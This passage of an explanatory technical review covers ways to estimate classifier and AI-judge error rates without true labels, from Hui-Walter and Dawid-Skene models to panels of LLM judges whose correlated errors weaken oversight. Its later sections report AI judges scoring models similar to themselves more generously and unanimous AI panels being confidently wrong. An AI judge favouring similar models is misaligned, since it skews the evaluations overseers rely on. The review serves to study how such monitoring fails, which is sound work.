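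They compared the online version with the Rand index, a clustering measure they used as a rough guide to accuracy. On the tumour data, the method estimated the random forest's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and negatives) at 96%. The Rand index was 78%, and the classifier's true accuracy was 86%. For the support vector machine, the method's estimate was 73%, the Rand index was 82%, and the true accuracy was 90%. They call the method a clear improvement over the Rand index, but the index was closer to the truth for both classifiers on the tumour data. The method was closer on the census data.

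### When the second grader copies the first

The worst failure occurs when the reference is a copy of the labeller. Suppose a model catches 70% of spam and wrongly flags 20% of legitimate posts. It flags 25% of a batch that is 10% spam and 45% of a batch that is 50% spam. A copy flags exactly the same posts. Because the two never disagree, the only solution in which both graders beat chance is that neither makes mistakes and the batches contain 25% and 45% spam. This solution fits the data perfectly, and more posts would only make the estimates look more certain. The model actually mislabels 21% of the first batch and 25% of the second.

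Partial dependence causes a smaller bias in the same direction. In *The Effect of Conditional Dependence on the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, Vacek (1985) added terms for shared errors to Hui and Walter's equations and worked out how ignoring those errors affects the estimates. Walter and Irwig (1988) summarize her results in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the method generally underestimates their error rates, by an amount that doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The estimated share of infected people can be too high or too low.

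The size of the bias is easy to calculate for two graders that both have the error rate $e$ on positive and on negative items. If they err independently, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the items. If their errors have a correlation $\rho$ among items with the same true label, they disagree on only $1-\rho$ times as many. The method attributes all the disagreement to independent errors, so its estimate $\hat e$ satisfies

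$$\hat e(1-\hat e)=(1-\rho)\,e(1-e).$$

For graders that are really wrong on 10% of the items, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagreement rate | Estimated error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Medical statisticians have often found the bias tolerable. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that it is generally small even when another patient characteristic moderately affects both tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found biased estimates and unreliable intervals when an analysis ignored dependence, but concluded that ignoring it was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

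That conclusion may not hold for AI graders, which can share many more errors than two unrelated medical tests. At a correlation of 0.5, the raw disagreement rate in the table is 9.0%, much closer to the true error rate of 10% than the method's estimate of 4.7%. In this example, once the correlation is above about 0.3, treating the second grader as correct gives a better estimate of the first grader's error rate than the method does.

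### Adding dependence to the model

Later models try to estimate the dependence instead of assuming it away. Models of this kind are called latent-class models, because the true label is a hidden, or latent, category. Dendukuri and Joseph, following Vacek, write the probability that an infected person tests positive on both tests as

$$s_1s_2+c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the covariance of the two results among infected people. It is zero if the tests err independently and positive if they tend to miss the same people. A second term, $c_a$, does the same for uninfected people. In another version of their model, each person has a hidden intensity, such as the severity of the disease, that makes both tests more or less likely to get that person right.

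The two covariances bring the number of unknowns to eight, but two tests and two groups still give only six free counts. Dendukuri and Joseph, who had only one group, make up for the missing information with prior distributions, which state how plausible each value is before the analysis. For the Strongyloides data, specialists in tropical disease put the stool examination's sensitivity between 7% and 47% and the blood test's between 63% and 92%. These priors rule out many explanations that fit the counts. But they still influence the answer no matter how many people take the tests, because the data can't distinguish between the remaining explanations.

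An analyst needs some reason to expect dependence between particular tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, added covariances for two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process. With AI labels, there would be an obvious reason to expect dependence between two models from the same company, or between two prompts to the same model. Medical researchers can often draw on earlier studies of a test's sensitivity, but an auditor of a new model may have nothing comparable.

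### What a third batch or a third grader adds

Hui and Walter's model fits six unknowns to six free counts, so it usually reproduces the data exactly whether or not its assumptions are true. Slote and Lee suggest checking for independence with a G-test, which compares the observed counts with those the model predicts. The test can't work in the basic design with two graders and two batches, because the two sets of counts normally match. The only sign that an assumption is false is when the equations have no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative error rate, and even that may be due to sampling error.

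A third batch adds three free counts and one unknown, for a total of nine free counts and seven unknowns. With more counts than unknowns, the auditor can test whether one set of error rates fits all three batches, and may notice if the graders do worse on one of them.

But a third batch doesn't reveal shared errors if the dependence is the same in every batch. Adding the two covariances makes nine unknowns for nine counts, but the equations still have no unique solution. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, two independent graders with an error rate of 4.7% would produce the same counts as the real graders in every batch, if the shares of positives were somewhat different from the real ones. The auditor doesn't know the real shares, so even a hundred batches wouldn't show which pair of graders produced the counts.

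A third grader can help more. Three graders and two batches give 14 free counts for eight unknowns, and one batch is enough if the three graders' errors are independent. If two of the three share errors and the third doesn't, those two agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the model fits badly. Walter and Irwig warn that tests of fit may have little power to detect dependence, and that a bad fit can have other causes, such as error rates that change over time. The third grader also must not share the other two's errors. A third tuberculin test would probably miss the same people who don't react to tuberculin, while a chest X-ray might find some of them.

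## Ranking classifiers by how often they agree

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the best-known method for estimating error rates from a single batch of items labelled by three or more independent graders. Dawid and Skene wanted to assess doctors who had judged the same cases when nobody knew the correct answers.

Their method alternates between two easy steps. The first uses a guess at the true labels to count how often each grader is wrong. The second uses those error rates to work out the most probable label for each item, giving more weight to better graders. The method usually starts from the majority vote and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. It is an early use of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden quantities.

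Suppose two labels are equally common, and three graders are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever label is correct. If the auditor treats the majority vote as the truth, the graders appear to be right 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. The weakest grader gains the most, because its own vote helps decide the majority. One round of EM changes the estimates to about 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds bring them close to the true values.

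EM improves on the majority vote by treating each label as a probability. When the first grader disagrees with the other two, a majority vote always counts the first grader as wrong, but the majority is right only 51% of the time, because one 90% grader is nearly as good as an 80% grader and a 70% grader together. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* points out that accuracies calculated from a majority vote always look plausible, even when the graders' errors are far from independent.

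Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) note in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that EM often stops at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The solution it finds depends on the starting guess.

### An exact solution for three graders

The three-grader example can also be solved directly. Score each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A grader's average score is then

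$$b=2\times\text{accuracy}-1,$$

which is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three graders. With two labels, a pair of graders agrees when both are right or both are wrong, so the product of their scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average product is therefore the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, which the auditor can observe. Call it $m_{12}$ for graders 1 and 2. If their errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

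$$m_{12}=b_1b_2,\qquad m_{13}=b_1b_3,\qquad m_{23}=b_2b_3.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

$$b_1^2=\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

In the example, the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the items, so $m_{12}$, $m_{13}$ and $m_{23}$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $b_1^2$ is 0.64, $b_1$ is 0.8, and the first grader's accuracy is 90%. Swapping the graders in the same formula gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two. The auditor has to take the positive square roots, which assumes the graders do better than chance.

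The graders must also be clearly better than chance, because the method divides by $m$, and the result is meaningless when $m$ is small compared with its standard error. If three graders are each right 55% of the time, $m=0.01$ for each pair, while the standard error of $m$ in a sample of 1,000 items is about 0.03.

### When two of the three share errors

If graders 1 and 2 erred independently, they would both be wrong on 2% of the items. Suppose they are both wrong on 6% instead, and grader 3 still errs independently of them. Graders 1 and 2 now disagree on 18% of the items, so $m_{12}$ rises to 0.64. The other two values stay the same.

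| Both 1 and 2 wrong | $m_{12}$ | Grader 1 (really 90%) | Grader 2 (really 80%) | Grader 3 (really 70%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% (independent) | 0.48 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 6% | 0.64 | 96.2% | 84.6% | 67.3% |
| 8% | 0.72 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 101.6% | 88.7% | 65.5% |

The method overrates the two graders that share errors and underrates the independent one. In the last row, grader 1's estimated accuracy is above 100%, which is impossible, so the auditor knows something is wrong. But the estimates become impossible only when the pair shares errors on more than 8.75% of the items, which is nearly all of grader 1's errors, so the auditor gets no warning in the rows for 6% and 8%.

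*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* uses such impossible results to reject groups of classifiers whose errors are too dependent. It also describes a stricter check. Every true accuracy on a finite set of items is a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the solution contains an irrational square root, the errors on that set weren't exactly independent. The 6% row fails this check. But graders that are independent in general will almost always fail it too, because their errors overlap slightly more or less than expected in any given sample.

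Shared errors can also reverse the ranking. Suppose graders 1 and 2 are each right on 70% of the items, and grader 3 is right on 80%. If their errors were independent, graders 1 and 2 would both be wrong on 9% of the items. If they are both wrong on more than 11%, the method ranks grader 3 last. If they are both wrong on 20%, the method estimates their accuracy at about 89% each and grader 3's at about 65%.

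Graders can share errors even without similar training, because some items are harder than others. Suppose three graders get every easy item right and 60% of the hard ones, half the items are hard, and the errors on hard items are independent. Each grader is 80% accurate, but $m$ is 0.52 for every pair, so the method estimates each grader's accuracy at 86%, and nothing in the result looks wrong.

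### More graders

Usually graders aren't equally accurate on both labels, and the labels aren't equally common. Parisi and colleagues handle this by using the covariance of two graders' labels, coded as +1 and −1, which measures how much more often they agree than their label totals alone would predict. If errors are independent, the covariance of graders $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_{ij}=(1-\delta^2)\,b_ib_j,$$

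where $b_i$ is now grader $i$'s sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, and $\delta$ is the share of positive items minus the share of negative ones. Apart from a factor of four that comes from the coding, this is the excess in Hui and Walter's tuberculosis example.

Every entry off the diagonal of the covariance table is then the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The diagonal doesn't follow this pattern, so the method estimates it from the other entries. A table that follows the pattern throughout is called a rank-one matrix, and its leading eigenvector gives those numbers, up to a common scale. Methods that use eigenvectors this way are called spectral. With 33 graders there are 528 pairs and only 33 numbers to find, so random errors in individual covariances partly cancel out.

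The eigenvector ranks the graders by balanced accuracy but doesn't give the accuracy itself, because the unknown factor $1-\delta^2$ shrinks all the covariances when one label is rare. A grader with a balanced accuracy of 75% on evenly split items gives the same value as a grader with 92% on items of which only 10% are positive.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, removed this limitation. They also look at three graders at a time and average the product of the three deviations from each grader's mean label. If $v_i=b_i\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ is the number that the covariances give for grader $i$, this average is

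$$T_{ijk}=\alpha\,v_iv_jv_k,\qquad \alpha=\frac{-2\delta}{\sqrt{1-\delta^2}}.$$

The auditor can estimate $\alpha$ from the data and solve for $\delta$. With grader $i$'s mean label $\mu_i$, its sensitivity is then

$$s_i=\frac12\left(1+\mu_i+v_i\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}}\right),$$

and a similar formula gives its accuracy on negative items. Alternatively, the auditor can try many values of $\delta$ and keep the one that fits all the labels best, which was more accurate in their simulations. Both versions need stronger independence than the ranking does. For the ranking, any two graders must err independently, while the first version requires this of any three and the second of all the graders together.

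With more than two labels, Jaffe and colleagues reduce the problem to a series of two-way splits, which lets them estimate how often each grader correctly identifies items with each label. But they prove that this method can't in general determine which wrong labels a grader gives instead.

### Tests on real classifiers

Parisi and colleagues first simulated 100 independent classifiers with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%. With 600 unlabelled items, their method ranked the best classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. The results were about as good when a third of the classifiers belonged to a "cartel" aimed at a different set of answers, unrelated to the true ones. A cartel adds a second pattern to the covariances, and the method follows the stronger of the two, so it failed once the cartel was too large.

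If all the graders belong to the cartel, their agreement again forms a single pattern, but that pattern reflects their shared rule instead of the correct answers. Suppose several graders follow the same flawed rule, such as preferring the longer answer, and the rule is right on 80% of the items. If each grader independently follows it 95% of the time, the method will estimate their accuracy at 95%, when it is actually 77%. Adding more graders of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because their answers would fit the same pattern.

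The real-world test used 33 standard classifiers, including decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and neural networks, on 17 datasets whose subjects ranged from breast cancer to stock prices. The classifier that the ranking method put first had a median true rank, over repeated runs, of first in 3 datasets, second in 7, third in 3, fourth in 2, fifth in 1 and eighth in 1. This is a good result for a method that uses no true labels, but it concerns only the ranking, not error rates.

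These classifiers fit the independence assumption better than most AI graders would. They used different algorithms, and for nine of the datasets each one trained on its own 500 items. Many of their mistakes would have come from chance features of those small training sets, which differed between classifiers. The top-ranked classifier was always among the true top three in these nine datasets. In the other eight, each classifier trained on a random 90% of the same few hundred items, and the top-ranked classifier's true rank ranged from second to eighth. The average departure from independence was also larger in those eight, at 1.1 percentage points compared with 0.4. The two groups of datasets differ in other ways, such as size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

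The summary figures also make it hard to tell where the independence assumption failed. Parisi and colleagues say that it roughly held for ACS, a dataset about the location of US communities, but not for LASTFM, a dataset of song tags on which many classifiers made identical errors. Yet the average departure from independence was slightly smaller for LASTFM, and the leading pattern explained more of the variation (78%, compared with 70% for ACS). An auditor who took the dominance of one pattern as a sign of independence would have wrongly trusted LASTFM more than ACS.

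Jaffe and colleagues trained ten classifiers on 200 random items each and repeated this 30 times on each of five datasets. Their test on real data measures how well a weighted vote of the classifiers does when the weights are based on their estimated accuracies. On a dataset of telescope signals, their weights raised the vote's balanced accuracy by about 2 points over Parisi and colleagues' weights. That suggests the estimates were useful, but a weighted vote can improve even if the estimates are quite inaccurate.

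### Using facts about the labels

Two labels for the same item can contradict each other. If one classifier labels "Lima" a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. Platanios and colleagues used such contradictions in a later method for NELL, the system that learned facts from web pages. Their earlier method estimated error rates from how often the classifiers agreed. The later one adds logical rules about which categories exclude each other and which contain others, such as the rule that every cat must also be an animal.

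The method gives each possible label and each error rate a value between 0 and 1, then searches for values that break the rules as little as possible. One set of rules links the classifiers' labels to the true ones. For example, if a classifier isn't making an error, its label should be the true label. The rules can also help with the problem that reversing every label leaves the agreement rates unchanged. With seven mutually exclusive categories, reversing the labels would put each bird in six categories at once, which the rules forbid.

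They tested it with six classifiers and 553,940 noun phrases, once with seven mutually exclusive categories and once with eleven categories and both kinds of rule. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Seven categories | Eleven categories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Agreement rates (earlier method) | 4.3 | 5.8 |
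| Logical rules | 2.5 | 3.0 |

These figures are the published ones divided by six, the number of classifiers. The published measure has "mean" in its name, but it is defined as a sum over the classifiers, and the results for ranks are too large to be averages. The average error in rank can't exceed 3 with six classifiers, but one method has a score of 12.0. The published figure for the new method with seven categories is 0.152, which would be a gap of 15 points if it were an average. Dividing it by six gives about 2.5 points, which is consistent with the abstract's claim that the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy.

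The logical rules clearly helped, while the earlier agreement method did worse than a majority vote. It also did worse than the majority vote on two tasks without logical constraints, one with NELL data and one in which classifiers used brain scans to tell which passage of a story a person was reading. Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote on the brain scans. On the NELL task it had the largest error of any method tested, about 15 times that of the majority vote. This may be because the NELL classifiers shared many errors, as Platanios and colleagues had found earlier.

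Rules of this kind bring in outside information, so they can expose some errors that the classifiers share. But they can't expose a mistake that is consistent with the rules. If every classifier calls a certain river a lake, and none also calls it a river, the labels break no rule.

### Accuracies that the counts rule out

A more cautious approach makes no assumption about shared errors and works out which accuracies are possible. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024), the auditor sets a standard, such as being right on more than half of the items with each label. A computer then checks, for every possible number of truly positive items, whether the graders could all meet the standard. If there is no number for which they could, it raises an alarm.

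Suppose two graders each label the same 100 posts, and the standard is to be right on more than half of the spam and more than half of the legitimate posts. The first grader calls 90 posts spam and 10 legitimate, so it can meet the standard only if there are fewer than 20 legitimate posts, and therefore more than 80 spam posts. The second grader calls only 10 posts spam, so it can meet the standard only if there are fewer than 20 spam posts. These conditions contradict each other, so at least one grader fails the standard, however their errors are related.

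A general limit follows from the same reasoning. A grader can't be right on more items with a given label than the number of times it used that label. If two graders are both right on at least a share $x$ of the items with every label, then $x$ times the true number of items with label $\ell$ can't exceed the smaller of their two totals, $R_{1\ell}$ and $R_{2\ell}$. Adding this up over all the labels, for $n$ items, gives

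$$x\le\frac1n\sum_\ell\min(R_{1\ell},R_{2\ell}).$$

For the two spam graders, the limit is $(10+10)/100$, or 20%. Two graders that each use both labels equally often have a limit of 100%, so their totals can never trigger the alarm.

Corrada-Emmanuel later applied the idea to language-model judges in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025). The paper's example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot replies from MT-Bench, where graders can also call a tie. A panel of the benchmark's authors chose reply A 5 times, reply B 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. According to the paper, these totals trigger the alarm for any standard above 46%.

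The counts don't support that figure. The limit above is $(4+10+3)/25$, or 68%, and both graders could meet a standard of 66% if the true labels were as follows.

| True label | Items | Authors right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The authors' six mistakes would all be ties, and GPT-4's three mistakes would all be votes for B, which matches the published totals exactly. This solution also fits the item-by-item counts in Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. So the evidence rules out only standards above two-thirds.

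The graders failed a 50% standard. By majority vote of the human experts, 7 of the 25 comparisons were ties. GPT-4 called only 3 ties, so it could have been right on at most 43% of the real ones, and Corrada-Emmanuel puts its actual accuracy on ties at about 14%. An auditor who knew how many ties to expect could have proved the failure without knowing which comparisons were tied.

If the calculation is right, an alarm proves that at least one grader is at fault, but it can't identify which one. The proof doesn't require random sampling, because it concerns only the items that the graders labelled, and it allows for every possible pattern of shared errors. It does require that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful for some of these comparisons, since human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

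The absence of an alarm proves very little about the graders' accuracy. In the earlier example of 20 disagreements in 1,000 items with two possible labels, an alarm for overall accuracy would go off only if the standard were above 99%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm can't detect graders that all fail in the same way.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction turns agreement into a reward. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports that nobody can check directly, such as product reviews. In a simple version, someone predicts a second person's answer before and after seeing the first person's. The first person's score is

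$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{second answer}\mid\text{first answer})}{\Pr(\text{second answer})},$$

which is positive if the first answer made the second one easier to predict.

Suppose two labels are equally common, the second grader is right 70% of the time, and the graders' errors are independent. A first grader that is right 80% of the time will agree with the second on 62% of items and score 0.029 on average. One that is right 90% of the time will average 0.052. If the 80% grader always gave the opposite of its actual answer, its average score would fall to −0.088.

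Peer prediction usually guarantees that honesty is a grader's best strategy if everyone else is honest and the predictor correctly models how honest answers are related. Graders could still score higher if they all adopted some other strategy. For example, if both graders reported whether the question had an even number of words, and the predictor had learned this pattern, each answer would predict the other perfectly. If even and odd counts were equally common, the average score would be 0.69.

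Shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose the first grader is right 70% of the time but makes mostly the same mistakes as the second, so they agree on 90% of the items. The first grader's average score is then 0.37, about seven times that of the independent 90% grader. Like the three-grader formula, this version ranks graders by accuracy only if their errors are independent.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision (2026)* applies peer prediction to language models. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered questions in 85 subjects. A small model from another company, Mistral-7B-v0.3, was the only "expert" in the scoring. Larger models got higher average scores, and scores tended to be higher in subjects where accuracy was higher.

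The theory alone predicts this only for models trained on the peer-prediction reward, since other models have no incentive to maximize it. But training Llama on the reward seemed to change the model little, so the paper suggests that the scores may also work for models not trained on it. The experiment gives this some support, but telling 8 billion parameters from 405 billion within one family is a fairly easy test, and the paper uses size partly as a stand-in for the quality of the models' reasoning. An auditor would more often need to compare similar models from different companies, where differences in shared errors could outweigh differences in accuracy. The scores also aren't error rates, and converting them would require trusted labels or an assumption about how the models' errors are related.

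## Nine AI judges voting as one reference

An auditor who doesn't trust any single AI judge can ask several and use their majority vote as the reference. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join. For example, if nine independent judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, their majority is right on 90%.

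Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a real panel falls short of this. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated their majority as the true label.

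### Effective votes

Kohli gives each judge a record with a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The average correlation between two judges' records, over all 36 pairs, is $\bar\phi$. A panel of $k$ judges then has

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

effective votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. If every record has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\bar\phi$, the share of judges that are wrong about an item has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

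At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges have $9/(1+8\times0.44)$, or 1.99, effective votes. A hundred judges would have 2.24, and the limit is $1/0.44$, or about 2.3, however many judges vote. Kohli found this correlation on RewardBench, a fourth test in which judges pick the better of two chatbot replies. The correlation was somewhat lower on the language-inference datasets.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Limit for any number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
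|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 2.8 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 3.0 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 2.3 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs independently of the others. The simulation sets these rates separately for each true label and for three levels of human disagreement, so it allows for some items being harder than others.

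The panel never clearly beat its best member, but an auditor needs true labels to know which member that is. The panel did beat the average judge, labeling 72.0% of the MNLI items correctly compared with 67.5%. Two independent judges of average accuracy would also be right 67.5% of the time if they broke ties at random, and three would be right at least 75% of the time. The panel's accuracy falls between these figures, as one would expect from 2.18 effective votes.

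Adding more judges hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that a panel of 32 models had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three tasks from the same collection of human labels.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. An auditor who used unanimous verdicts as trusted labels would therefore accept many wrong ones.

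A panel has a further drawback as a reference for another AI system. Suppose the labeller is a tenth model, and its errors correlate with each judge's as strongly as the judges' errors correlate with each other. The correlation between the labeller's errors and the share of judges that are wrong is then

$$\bar\phi\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}},$$

which is 0.62 for nine judges at $\bar\phi=0.44$. Voting cancels many of the mistakes that only one or two judges make and keeps the ones that most of them make, which the labeller is also likely to make. So the panel may make fewer mistakes than a typical judge, but the labeller probably shares a larger fraction of them, which makes the disagreement rate more likely to understate the labeller's error rate.

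### Shared mistakes or ambiguous questions

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items with the most disagreement among human annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The fact that some labels are harder to recognize doesn't fully explain the correlation either. Among items with the same true label, the panel had between 1.85 and 2.40 effective votes, so the judges' errors weren't independent in the way the methods in the last two sections require.

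Kohli also estimates that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on ten labels drawn at random from the human annotations for each item. This comparison is biased in favor of people, because when most annotators make the same mistake, their answer becomes the true label and the mistake isn't counted as an error.

### Whether different developers' models make different mistakes

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. They had proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and letting the versions vote, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test inputs. Most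 versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Language models have more in common than those students' programs did, because their developers use much of the same training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

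In Kim and colleagues' regression, which accounts for accuracy and other recorded features, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

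Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the right one. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and the comparison will count this as a shared error. As models get better, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the key.

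In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same developer than between other pairs (by 0.047 on MNLI), though the panel had few same-developer pairs. The three highest correlations were between models from different developers, the highest being 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. An auditor who picks judges from different companies therefore can't assume that the judges' errors are independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

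Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how such similarity affects grading. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the similarity is $(0.80-0.653)/(1-0.653)$, or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives every option instead of just its top answer.

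Nine judges then graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to itself, which extends earlier findings that judges favour their own output. Some of this preference is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after accounting for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

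Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so if the trend has continued, newer panels may have even fewer effective votes.

### AI juries and Rwandan clinicians

Many audits have no answer key, and people disagree about the right answer. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI judges and clinicians scored medical advice for community health workers in Rwanda. Each of the 524 questions had up to six answers, five from AI models and one from a local clinician, for a total of about 3,000. Six other Rwandan clinicians, in two groups of three, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as medical accuracy, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians in each group scored every answer separately,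 then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point, with the third as supervisor.

Five AI judges scored the same answers. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge or jury | Criteria on which it matched the clinicians |
|---|---:|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 |
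| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |
| Jury, equal weights | 1 of 11 |
| Jury, weights that minimize squared error | 4 of 11 |
| Jury, weights that minimize absolute error | 5 of 11 |

These results are for answers in English. The juries averaged the five judges' scores. Averaging can help when judges err in opposite directions, and here GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 of the 11 criteria while Gemini was too lenient on 8. But the equal-weight jury did worse than three of its members. The best jury beat Claude by one criterion, and even that lead is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores on the same 11 criteria.

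The clearest failure was on demographic bias. The AI judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers. Weighting the judges differently could not have fixed this, because any weighted average of perfect scores is also perfect.

Average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of AI judges, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, and only 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician. An auditor who saw only the AI scores would have missed that last figure and had little reason to worry.

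Williams and colleagues point out that an AI judge may sometimes disagree with clinicians because its score is closer to the right answer. The prompt also contained no Rwandan medical guidelines, and adding them might have improved the judges' scores. Juries did have one advantage over most single judges, in that their accuracy changed less when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

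Juries can do much better on narrower questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models decided whether given facts were present in summaries of medical records. For one summarizing system, the jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, higher than that of any single AI judge. A single physician's kappa was 0.67, though the intervals overlapped. AI judges are much less likely to make the same mistakes when checking whether a text contains a given fact than when judging whether medical advice is biased.

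### Voting rules that allow for shared errors

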